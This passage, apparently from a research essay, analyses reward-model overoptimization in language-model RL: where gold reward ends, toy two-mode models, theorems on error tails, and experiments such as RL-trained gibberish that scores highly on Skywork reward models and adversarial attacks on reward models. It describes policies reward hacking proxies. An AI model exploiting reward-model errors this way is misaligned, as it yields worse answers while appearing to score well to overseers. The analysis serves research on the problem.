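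Pass rates, the share of answers that pass an automatic test, have the minimum closest to the average of all. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) analyzes pass/fail rewards standardized as in the RL method GRPO, which takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the pass rate is p, a pass becomes √((1 − p)/p) and a fail becomes −√(p/(1 − p)). The minimum is therefore 1 standard deviation below the average at a pass rate of 50%, 3 standard deviations below at 90%, and a third of a standard deviation below at 10%.

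For a given range and mean, pass/fail scores have the minimum closest to the mean, measured in standard deviations. For any score r between a and b with mean μ, the product (r − a)(b − r) is never negative. Its mean is (μ − a)(b − μ) minus the variance, so the variance is at most (μ − a)(b − μ). The minimum is therefore at least √((μ − a)/(b − μ)) standard deviations below the mean, and for pass/fail scores it is exactly that far below. On finer scales, the minimum is usually further below the mean. If a 1-to-10 judge gives the base policy's answers a mean score of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the minimum is 4 standard deviations below the mean.

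### Which limits a gold curve could reach

The invented curves from the previous section show roughly how large the distances are. Both curves have α = 1, with β = 0.5 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for RL, and gold reward is in standard deviations of the base policy's scores.

| Scale minimum, relative to the base policy's mean | Best-of-n curve reaches it at | RL curve reaches it at |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (pass/fail, 50% pass rate) | 7.5 nats, about 4,700 samples | not applicable: the peak of 1.8 is above the scale's maximum of 1 |
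| −4 (the 1-to-10 judge above) | 16 nats, about 24 million samples | 400 nats |
| −10 (linear head, width 1,024) | 31 nats, about 100 trillion samples | 840 nats |

Best-of-n experiments can reach only the pass/fail minimum. The 2022 run of 60,000 samples would have gone well beyond it, so a pass-rate curve that followed the formula up to that point would have had to bend before the experiment ended. If the gold scores have normal tails, the linear head's minimum wouldn't matter even with unlimited samples, because the best-of-n curve already conflicts with the sub-Gaussian limit at about 23 nats.

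RL can go further, and the minimum of a 1-to-10 judge could plausibly stop gold reward from falling there. Many kinds of bad text would get a 1 from such a judge, so a policy could reach the minimum without finding the worst possible answer. A reward model with a linear head reaches its minimum only at a very particular hidden vector, which optimization against the proxy doesn't target. If the gold curve from such a model does level off, it's probably because the texts the proxy scores highest get a fairly constant gold score, well above the lowest number the network could output.

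## Where does gold reward end when the proxy is fully optimized?

For a single prompt, gold reward ends at the gold score of the text with the highest proxy reward, because full optimization puts all the probability on that text. That score need not be the lowest the gold model gives to any text, and this reasoning doesn't depend on the minimum of the gold model's scale.

### The text with the highest proxy reward

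Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the text with the highest proxy reward, y*, or on several texts if they tie. This collapse would happen even with perfect exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

As n grows, best-of-n approaches the same policy. If the base policy writes y* with probability p, best-of-n fails to return y* with probability (1 − p)^n, the chance that none of the n answers is y*.

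RL is usually idealized as exponential tilting. This multiplies the base probability of each text by e^(λr), where r is the text's proxy reward and λ is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The tilted policy is the exact optimum of RL with a KL penalty of weight 1/λ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If y* scores one point above another text, each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the odds in favor of y* by about 2.7, so the probability of every other text approaches zero as λ grows. Removing the penalty doesn't prevent this. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log-probability ratio between any two outcomes changes linearly with training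 time under idealized learning dynamics, much as it does in a tilted policy whose λ grows steadily.

Gold reward reaches its end level once the policy writes only y*. For a set of prompts, this level is the average gold score of the y* texts, one per prompt. Some of these texts may be good. In the riddle example from 2022, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 had the highest gold score in the series.

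Gold reward ends at its lowest attainable score only if, on every prompt, the proxy's highest-scoring text y* is also the gold model's lowest-scoring text. If y* had a gold score like that of a random answer from the base policy, gold reward would end near the base policy's average. It can end far below that average only if the proxy's errors are largest on texts that the gold model scores badly. Repeated phrases may well be such texts, but there is no general reason to expect them to be the worst possible.

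### The horizontal axis ends too

A policy that always writes one text y is −log π₀(y) nats from the base policy, where π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of writing y. A fully optimized policy is therefore a definite distance from the base policy.

The distance is smaller when texts tie for the top score, as many do under the pass/fail rewards studied in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the tilted policy approaches the base policy restricted to the passing texts, and its KL divergence approaches the negative log of their total base probability. In the paper's toy example, three of five outputs pass, with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The restricted policy doubles these probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy. A policy that always writes the first output earns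 the same reward but is 2.3 nats from it.

Dymetman argues that real networks, which generally can't represent the restricted policy exactly, tend to collapse further, onto a few of the top texts. If the top texts differ in gold reward, the final level depends on which ones the network still produces.

The standard expression for the best-of-n divergence grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh shows that it is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own reward, and the rewards have a continuous distribution. For finitely many outputs, Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true divergence by an amount that eventually grows like log(np), where p is the base probability of y*. They also propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the selected output. If the same output keeps being selected, the estimate levels off at −log p, as the true divergence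 does.

Whether an experimenter would see a floor therefore depends on the choice of axis. Plotted against true KL divergence, the curve of a tilted policy stops at a point without flattening, because further optimization can't move the policy. The same curve continues as a horizontal line when plotted against training steps, λ or the standard best-of-n expression.

A reward curve plotted against true KL can have a flat stretch if the policy keeps changing while the reward does not. Dymetman's toy policy could drift from 0.69 to 2.3 nats this way. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some policy changes increase KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward.

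### A model with two kinds of text

A simple model shows what the whole curve can look like. Suppose almost all of the base policy's answers are ordinary text, with proxy rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut off at 7. At each proxy reward, the mean gold reward of these answers is 0.6 times the proxy reward. The remaining answers, about one in 485 million (probability e^(−20)), are degenerate and have a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of −5.

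Tilting turns the ordinary rewards into a normal distribution with mean λ, so their mean gold reward becomes 0.6λ. The total weight of ordinary text grows by a factor of e^(λ²/2), and the weight of the degenerate mode by e^(10λ). If w is the share of degenerate answers, then

w/(1 − w) = e^(10λ − 20 − λ²/2).

The mean gold reward and the KL divergence are

R = (1 − w)·0.6λ − 5w,

KL = 20w + (1 − w)·λ²/2 + w log w + (1 − w) log(1 − w).

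The cutoff matters only at very large λ. Without it, ordinary text would have no highest proxy reward and would overtake the degenerate mode again at λ ≈ 17.7.

| λ | Share of degenerate answers | KL (nats) | d | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 1.7 | 1.2% | 1.6 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.8 | 1.94 | 0.46 |
| 2.25 | 49% | 10.4 | 3.23 | −1.78 |
| 2.5 | 87% | 17.4 | 4.17 | −4.14 |
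| 3 | 99.6% | 19.9 | 4.46 | −4.97 |
| No limit | 100% | 20 | 4.47 | −5 |

Gold reward peaks at 0.95, when only about one answer in 86 is degenerate. This peak comes before λ = 2.25, where the two kinds of text have equal weight and half of all answers are degenerate. The ordinary answers alone would average 1.35 there, at 2.5 nats, but the degenerate ones pull the overall average far below zero.

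From about 5 nats onward, gold reward follows the line 1.78 − 0.34·KL almost exactly, because λ hardly changes while the share of degenerate answers rises from a fifth to nearly all. Gold reward and KL are both close to weighted averages of the same two endpoints, so one is nearly a linear function of the other. Since KL is d², gold reward falls quadratically in d, as it does in the best-of-n formula.

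A quadratic can therefore fit the fall in gold reward well and still not show where it ends. The formula d(α − βd) with α = 1.24 and β = 0.54 stays within 0.3 of this curve up to 20 nats. At 36 nats it predicts a gold reward of −12, but no tilted policy in this model reaches that point. A researcher with data up to 16 nats would see a good fit and no sign that the curve was about to end.

Best-of-n gives a very different curve. The degenerate mode has the highest proxy reward, so best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n answers, which happens with probability of about 1 − e^(−n/485,000,000).

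| n | Standard KL expression (nats) | Probability of a degenerate winner | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.01% | 2.6 |
| 7 million | 14.8 | 1.4% | 3.0 |
| 50 million | 16.7 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 485 million | 19.0 | 63% | −1.8 |
| 5 billion | 21.3 | over 99.99% | −5.0 |
| 1 trillion | 26.6 | 100% | −5.0 |

Nearly the whole drop happens between 50 million and 5 billion samples. After that, the curve is flat on the standard axis, although the true divergence never exceeds 20 nats.

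At 10 nats, best-of-n has a gold reward of 2.6 in this model, and the tilted policy has about −1.6. They differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas tilting also uses the size of the proxy reward. A proxy reward of 10 instead of 7.1 would not affect best-of-n, but it would make the degenerate mode take over much earlier under tilting.

This order is the reverse of what Gao and colleagues observed, since their RL runs needed more KL than best-of-n. Gold reward also began to fall within the 10 nats that their best-of-n experiments covered, where the model's best-of-n curve is still rising. Their proxies must have had errors on texts much more probable than this degenerate mode, and their RL policies weren't close to tilted policies. The model's logic is useful, but its numbers don't describe those experiments.

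Ordinary validation would not reveal the degenerate mode. The proxy overrates it by 15 points, but it is so rare that it adds only 0.0000005 to the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this weakness by proving that best-of-n can lose quality once n passes a critical threshold. The proof assumes that true reward lies between 0 and a maximum, and that the experimenter knows only the proxy's mean squared error ε² under the base policy.

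*Best-of-Majority* (2025) shows that the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least of the order of √(nε²), where n is the number of samples and ε² is the proxy's mean squared error. The bound stays constant once that quantity reaches 1. A two-mode construction produces this rate. If a bad family of texts has a base probability of 1/n and the proxy overrates it by √(nε²), the family adds exactly ε² to the mean squared error, and best-of-n samples from it 63% of the time.

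The constant at large n fits the end-level argument, but it is weak evidence about real gold curves because it applies to the worst reward model compatible with a given error, on a scale that already has a minimum.

### What independent errors would do

Some theoretical work predicts a different final gold reward. It models the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility (here, the gold reward) and X is the proxy's error, and assumes V and X are independent. That final value then depends on the tails of X.

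Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues covers heavy-tailed errors and models optimization as keeping only answers with U ≥ t, for a rising threshold t. It makes three assumptions besides independence:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent draws of X exceeds a high value about twice as often as a single draw does.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

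Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] converges to E[V] as t grows, so utility returns to the base policy's level.

This happens because answers that pass a very high threshold t do so almost entirely through a huge error X. The tail of X is so flat there that slightly higher utility makes an answer hardly more likely to pass. For example, let utility V be standard normal and let X exceed x with probability 1/x³ for large x. The mean utility of the answers that pass is then about 3/t, which is 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100.

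Light-tailed errors have the opposite effect. By Theorem 6, if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal distribution, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then mean utility grows without limit as t rises. Theorem 4 gives the same result for RL with a shrinking KL penalty. Under these assumptions, utility does not fall to a floor.

Gold reward can't end below its starting level in either case. An answer with utility v passes the threshold with probability P(X ≥ t − v), which never decreases as v increases. Selection therefore gives higher-utility answers at least as much weight as lower-utility ones, so the mean can't fall below E[V]. The same argument works for tilting and best-of-n. A gold curve that ends below its starting point is thus evidence that errors and gold reward are dependent, whatever their tails look like.

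Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post by Thomas and Kwa that grew into the paper, objected that a return to the starting level is hardly a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had chosen the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill entirely, and that independence rules out anything worse. They left the worse cases to earlier work such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, in which a proxy omits some of the things people value.

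The other objection was that independence is implausible. A proxy usually tracks the goal in the situations that motivated it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated or opposed to the goal. For instance, smiling faces indicate happy people unless most of the faces are artificial.

The assumption that gold scores and errors are independent is especially hard to defend at the far end of a gold curve. Both are bounded on finite text. If they were exactly independent, some text would have both the highest gold score and the largest error. That text would have the highest proxy reward, so gold reward would end at its maximum. On real scores, the return to the base level in Theorem 5 could therefore describe only a middle stretch of the curve.

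Small departures from independence can also change the limit. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. This proxy is more accurate than one with the same normal error everywhere, but optimizing it no longer raises utility without limit.

The limit is 1, not 0 as they state. Among answers with V between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the smallest error to pass. At t = 20, an answer with V = 1 is more than 100 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0, and this advantage keeps growing with t. Their main point still holds, because light-tailed and unbiased errors can leave utility at a finite level.

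Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For large m, the mean goal among answers with a proxy above m is close to m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They consider errors with a smaller variance than the goal, which makes this coefficient positive, so the mean goal rises without limit as m grows.

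The normal case can't produce an overoptimization curve for any choice of a, b and c. The mean of the goal is a linear function of the proxy, so it either always rises or always falls. It can rise and then fall only if the relationship between the two changes between ordinary and extreme texts, as the two-mode model assumes.

In their second case, the goal G has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be large when G is small. Given G, the error exceeds x with probability exp(−G((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x above η, where b now sets how light the tail is. Among answers with an error above x, the mean of G is (η/x)^(b−1). With η = 1 and b = 3, this mean is 0.01 at x = 10.

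In the second case, the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value, so the end level is also the lowest attainable score. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had linked the difference between useless and harmful overoptimization to the tail of the error. The second case suggests that the relationship between error and goal matters at least as much.

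The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and they think dependence explains why Gao and colleagues still saw gold reward fall. They suggest that policies optimized for large errors may activate features of the proxy that lower an answer's true utility. They also allow that the reward models of 2022 may have had heavier-tailed errors.

### Will the optimizer find the degenerate text?

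"Fully optimized" means that the policy has found the text with the highest proxy reward, but an RL run learns only from answers it samples. In the two-mode model, a base policy would write one degenerate answer in every 485 million, and a training run is unlikely to sample that many. If no ordinary answer resembled the degenerate ones, the run might never find them and could end at the best ordinary text, with a gold reward of 4.2 instead of −5. Real degenerate texts often have milder versions, such as answers with some repetition, and a run could move through these step by step to the degenerate text.

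The degenerate text's distance in nats also matters. Under tilting, a text becomes competitive roughly when λ reaches that distance divided by the text's advantage in proxy reward, which is 20/10 = 2 in the model. The best sequence from Kwa and colleagues' search scored only 1.9 points above the base model's average, at a distance of about 700 nats per point. Using it in 1% of answers would require 13 nats and raise mean proxy reward by less than 0.03.

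A gibberish string of that kind would not take over until λ was around 700. Repeated phrases are probably much closer to the base policy, because a language model that has already written a phrase several times usually gives a high probability to writing it again. If the first 20 tokens add 3 nats each and the next 480 add 0.02 each, the whole text is only about 70 nats from the base policy.

### Several degenerate modes

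A proxy may have many degenerate modes, and then a flat stretch need not be the end. Suppose mode i is Kᵢ nats from the base policy and has proxy reward rᵢ. Under tilting, the logarithm of its weight is λrᵢ − Kᵢ, a straight line in λ, and the mode with the highest line dominates. The policy moves from mode 1 to mode 2 at

λ = (K₂ − K₁)/(r₂ − r₁).

If we add a second degenerate mode to the two-mode model, at 60 nats with proxy reward 14 and gold reward −3, the first degenerate mode takes over near λ = 2.25 and the second at λ = 10. Gold reward stays at −5 between about λ = 3 and λ = 9, then rises to −3. This plateau appears when gold reward is plotted against λ but not against true KL, because the policy stays at 20 nats while λ grows. The KL plot has only a corner there, where two nearly straight lines meet.

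Tilting produces a staircase only if each new mode takes more nats per additional point of proxy reward than the one before. If the second mode were at 30 nats with a proxy reward of 20, it would take over at λ = 1.56, before the first had gained any noticeable share.

Best-of-n would still reach both modes, the first at around e^20 samples and the second at around e^30, or 10 trillion. The best-of-n curve levels off at a mode if every more probable mode has a lower proxy reward and the next mode with a higher proxy reward is rarer by several powers of ten.

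Mean true reward under best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again as n grows. The one-turning-point theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* seems to rule this out, because it is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward. But suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Its mean is then 0.49 for n = 1, 0.93 for n = 6, 0.06 for n = 500 and 0.99 for n = 50,000.

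The average gold reward of all texts with the same proxy reward can rise and fall as proxy reward increases. Under both best-of-n and tilting, the gold curve can't turn more often than this average does. This guarantees at most one turning point only if the average turns at most once.

Averaging over prompts hides most of these sudden drops. Suppose each prompt has one degenerate mode, at a distance spread evenly across prompts between 10 and 40 nats. The share of prompts on which best-of-n has reached the degenerate mode then grows linearly with log n, from none at 10 nats to all at 40. If the drop is similar on every prompt, mean gold reward falls roughly linearly in KL, and so quadratically in d, even though each prompt has a sudden drop. The average keeps falling until best-of-n reaches the rarest degenerate modes, at about e^40 samples. A smooth quadratic decline in the average can occur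 even if gold reward has a fixed final level on every prompt, and many prompts may already have reached theirs. A curve can also level off for other reasons, such as the limited preference data in Aouad and colleagues' work.

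## What has been measured at the far end?

No published run settles whether gold reward levels off after it falls. Most experiments end soon after the peak, once the decline is visible, and the flat curves have other likely explanations. Researchers know more about how reward models score degenerate text. On one highly ranked reward model, average scores for gibberish range from 36 points below good answers to 26 points above them, depending on the kind of gibberish.

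### Scores for gibberish

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The scores had a single peak and a slightly longer tail on the high side. They also scored 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens that a Llama chat model had continued from five random tokens. Those scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. A long low tail weakens the limits on how fast gold reward can fall, but the study concentrated on extreme high scores.

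The search for high-scoring strings used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which uses the reward model's gradients to guide replacements of individual tokens. It ran for 1,000 iterations, and its best result scored only about 2.2.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched with RL instead and found much more extreme scores, though on different reward models. They took a language model's fluent answers, replaced every token according to a fixed table, and trained the language model on the reward model's score for the resulting nonsense, with no KL penalty. One version of the table shuffles the vocabulary at random. Another decodes the token numbers of one model's answer with a different model's vocabulary. They tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork series, and the Llama-based one ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

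| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Mean score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Answers with a shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.2 | – |
| Answers with a shuffled vocabulary, after training | 43.8 | 14.8 |
| Answers read with another model's vocabulary, after training | 33.6 | 16.9 |

Before training, the shuffled answers scored about 15 points lower than random tokens. Shuffling repeatedly turns common words into the same few odd tokens, so repetition may explain the difference. Even so, 9 of the 800 shuffled answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

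Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 21-point gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens means odds of about a billion to one. That is far beyond what preference data can measure, so the size of the gap probably comes mostly from extrapolation.

With the illustrative weights used earlier, a linear head on a network 4,096 wide can't score outside ±82. The optimized gibberish averaged 43.8, more than half of that limit, so the modest result of the Starling search was a poor guide to what reward models can output.

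After training, the eight answers to each prompt scored almost the same. The lowest averaged 42.8 and the highest 44.5, roughly as expected from a policy close to full optimization. However, Zhang and colleagues optimized and scored with the same reward model, so their runs show where a proxy curve can end but include no gold curve.

They also cut the answers from the version that swaps vocabularies to different lengths and scored the pieces. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and all pieces up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean score jumped from about 7 to above 30. With a shorter length limit, the policy would have had to produce different text, possibly with a very different gold score, so the end level of a gold curve may depend on the length limit.

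The worst text can be coherent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward in one run. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also affected the KL penalty, so the model learned to get low ratings while staying close to natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers, who call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output", were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

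That run pushed down the score of a reward model trained on human ratings. It is evidence of how low scores can go, but not of the level at the far end of an overoptimization curve, because training a policy to raise a proxy's score doesn't particularly steer it toward the text that people rate lowest.

### Gold scores for text that the proxy overrates

How far gold reward can fall depends on the gold scores of the texts that the proxy overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues searched for such texts in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They used preferences from their gold model, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, to train two 8-billion-parameter proxies that differed only in the order of their training data. Then they trained a policy to write answers that the first proxy scored above the prompt's average and the second scored as low as possible. Since both proxies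 learned from the same labels, a large disagreement suggested that the first was wrong.

An answer counted as a strict success if the first proxy scored it above average and its gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below the base policy's average. The method produced such an answer for 93% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts. These rates don't show how far below the threshold the gold scores fell.

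Ordinary overoptimization rarely produced such text. In the same setup, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against one proxy for 150 steps, three times as long as it took to reach peak performance. Only 1.3% of its answers on test prompts and 2.9% on training prompts were strict successes. If gold scores are normally distributed, 2.5% of the base policy's answers would fall that far below the average. The overtrained policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Even this far past the peak, it was nowhere near a degenerate mode.

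The gold model also has weaknesses. When the team attacked this 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks. Among other reward models, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated text without punctuation.

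If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same bad text, gold reward could end high. This may be uncommon, since Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred only weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. But these reward models came from separate training efforts, and a proxy trained on the gold model's own labels is more likely to inherit its errors.

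### Human judges past the peak

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. The policies' win rate rose under light optimization and then fell. At the far end, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

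The most heavily optimized policy was 250 nats from the supervised model it started from, which is very far for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. It is more than 5 nats per token, so the supervised model would have given a typical token in these summaries a probability of at most about 1 in 180. None of the other gold curves discussed here clearly goes further per token, but a policy may be able to. The best string in the Starling search had a rate of 10 nats per token, and at that rate a policy that always wrote the same 48-token text would be 480 nats away.

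The curve can't show whether human preference had levelled off, because it has a few points, each from a separately trained policy, and nothing was measured past the last one. The scale also has a minimum of zero, which would eventually flatten the curve even if the summaries kept getting worse.

The same team ran best-of-n up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats, again with human judges. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level when they selected for ROUGE.

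They also found that best-of-n and RL policies with the same average proxy reward had similar quality, even though the RL policy was further away in KL. So an RL curve that extends to hundreds of nats does not necessarily end with much worse text than a best-of-n curve that stops at 8.

### Best-of-n with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues studied how much preference data helps, so they recorded the peak of each gold curve and paid little attention to what happens after it. The peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons under both best-of-n and exponential tilting, though the fit was slightly worse with noisy labels.

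Their theory predicts a plateau instead of a fall. It treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The proxy in the theory is the posterior mean, which is the expected gold reward of an answer given the comparison data T:

r̂(i) = E[Rᵢ | T].

A policy that knows only the data and the prompt can't do better or worse on average than this proxy predicts. If J is the answer it picks, then

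E[R_J] = E[Σᵢ π(i | T)·E[Rᵢ | T]] = E[r̂(J)].

Expected gold reward thus equals expected proxy reward. Every policy that fits a smaller KL budget also fits a larger one, so the best achievable proxy reward can't decrease as the budget grows, and therefore neither can gold reward.

It also can't rise forever. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the data cover at most 2pM relevant answers on average. All other answers have a posterior mean of μ, so the policy gains nothing by choosing them. The gain is therefore at most

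σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, for example, this limit stops growing at 6.4 nats, where it is 3.6σ.

The plateau in this theory is the highest gold reward that the data can support, not a floor below the starting level. The plateau depends on a proxy that gives average scores to answers it has no information about, whereas a trained reward model extrapolates. In the two-mode example from the previous section, the proxy gave the degenerate text a reward of 10 although its gold reward was −5. A posterior mean based on data without any such text would have scored it near the average, and no amount of optimization would have selected it.

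The posterior mean is reliable only if the assumed distribution of rewards is right. Real gold scores differ from the normal model. In four example prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards, the skewness of the gold scores ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, so the low tails were longer than the high ones.

Best-of-n curves can fall further when the score distribution has a longer low tail. If scores are normally distributed, the curves from the 128 pools of 8,192 answers can't go lower than about 3.8 standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a flipped gamma distribution with a skewness of −0.75, the limit is about 5.6 standard deviations below the mean.

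A plateau at the end of these curves would be hard to recognize. At n = 8,192, the mean gold reward depends on a single answer per prompt. Suppose the gold scores of the top-ranked answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt. The measured change between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192 then has a standard error of about 0.05. The curve d − 0.25d² falls by 0.05 over this interval, so a single run couldn't distinguish it from a flat line. The steeper curve d − 0.5d² falls by 0.22, which would be easy to see.

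The tilted curves have a true end only because the pool is finite. At large λ, tilting picks the same answer from each pool as best-of-n does at n = 8,192, so gold reward plotted against λ must flatten. With a larger pool, gold reward could keep falling.

### How far RL runs have gone

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion, and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In most experiments they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

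Their best-of-n runs went up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours. Even so, they had difficulty observing overoptimization with best-of-n unless the labels were noisy. They ran RL for 3,000 steps and extended this to 6,000 for the largest proxy. Most of their plots stop at a KL of 150 because the downward trend is already visible there. An appendix shows some runs beyond that point, for single proxies with different KL penalties.

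It is unclear how far these runs went. For RL, Coste and colleagues estimate the KL divergence as the average of half the squared log-probability ratio between the new and old policies, which is a good approximation only when the policies are close. If they calculated it for whole answers, a plotted value of 150 means the root mean square of the log ratio was √300, so the true KL divergence was at most 17.3 nats. If they calculated it for each token and added the results, the true value could be as high as 277 nats for a 256-token answer.

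This also affects the shape of the curve, because gold reward is plotted against the square root of the estimate. If the estimate is for whole answers, the horizontal axis is roughly proportional to the KL divergence rather than to d. A fall that is quadratic in d would then look like a straight line, and a reader might think the decline was less steep than the best-of-n formula predicts.

The overoptimized policies wrote long, repetitive answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy named the right airport and then repeatedly called it a major hub. These answers are poor but still grammatical and on topic, so their scores are probably well above the lowest attainable.

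Stiennon and colleagues tested how their reward models scored two summaries of a post, its title written once and its title written twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the repeated title higher in about 15% of cases, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in about 42%. A larger gold model therefore doesn't necessarily penalize mild repetition more.

Prompt-by-prompt comparisons also suggest that gold reward had not reached its end level. Coste and colleagues compared policies trained on a single proxy with policies trained on an ensemble of five, whose reward was the average proxy score minus a penalty for disagreement. After 3,000 steps, the ensemble policy had the higher gold score on 60% of prompts without label noise and on 63% with it. The single-proxy policies still scored higher on about 40% of prompts, which would be unlikely if they were producing degenerate text on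 every prompt.

One of their experiments does contain a long flat stretch. They trained for 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01, and the gold reward of the ensemble policies stayed close to its best value. They conclude that performance would remain near the optimum however long training continued.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A penalty of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 100. Unless the proxy's rewards are very close together, an exactly tilted policy at that λ would almost always write the text with the highest proxy reward. So either the ensemble's highest-reward text also has a high gold score, or training was still far from this policy after 10,000 steps. The learning rate also fell by up to a factor of ten during training, which would flatten any curve plotted against steps. For single proxies, a penalty of 0.01 did not prevent the fall in gold reward. Preventing it took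 a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) provides some evidence that gold reward keeps falling. It ran RL for 15 epochs against a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and describes the gold curve, averaged over three runs, as concave down. A falling curve becomes concave up as it levels off, so this one had apparently not begun to level off.

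KL divergence alone doesn't indicate how close a run is to collapse. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a variant of RL that rewards randomness in the policy's output instead of penalizing distance from the base policy. KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse in models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar KL values. One model's gold curve could therefore level off at a KL where another's is still falling or hasn't started to fall.

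### A run that came close to the bottom of its scale

*Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model through 476 steps of RL. The paper measures true quality by accuracy on legal questions instead of with a gold reward model. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The sample is small, and the drop from step 15 to step 30 could easily be chance.

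The reported KL divergence at step 45 is 0.007 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, accuracy can differ from the base policy's by at most 6 percentage points at that divergence, so the figure can't be for whole answers if the drop in accuracy is real. It is probably an average per token, in which case the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats.

By the end of training, the model's accuracy had fallen 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 questions. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. If accuracy started near the 50% measured at step 15, it ended at about 7%. Like the win rates in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, accuracy can't go below zero, so it could hardly fall further even if the answers continued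 to get worse.

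## How do centering, scaling and bounded scales change the look of the tail?

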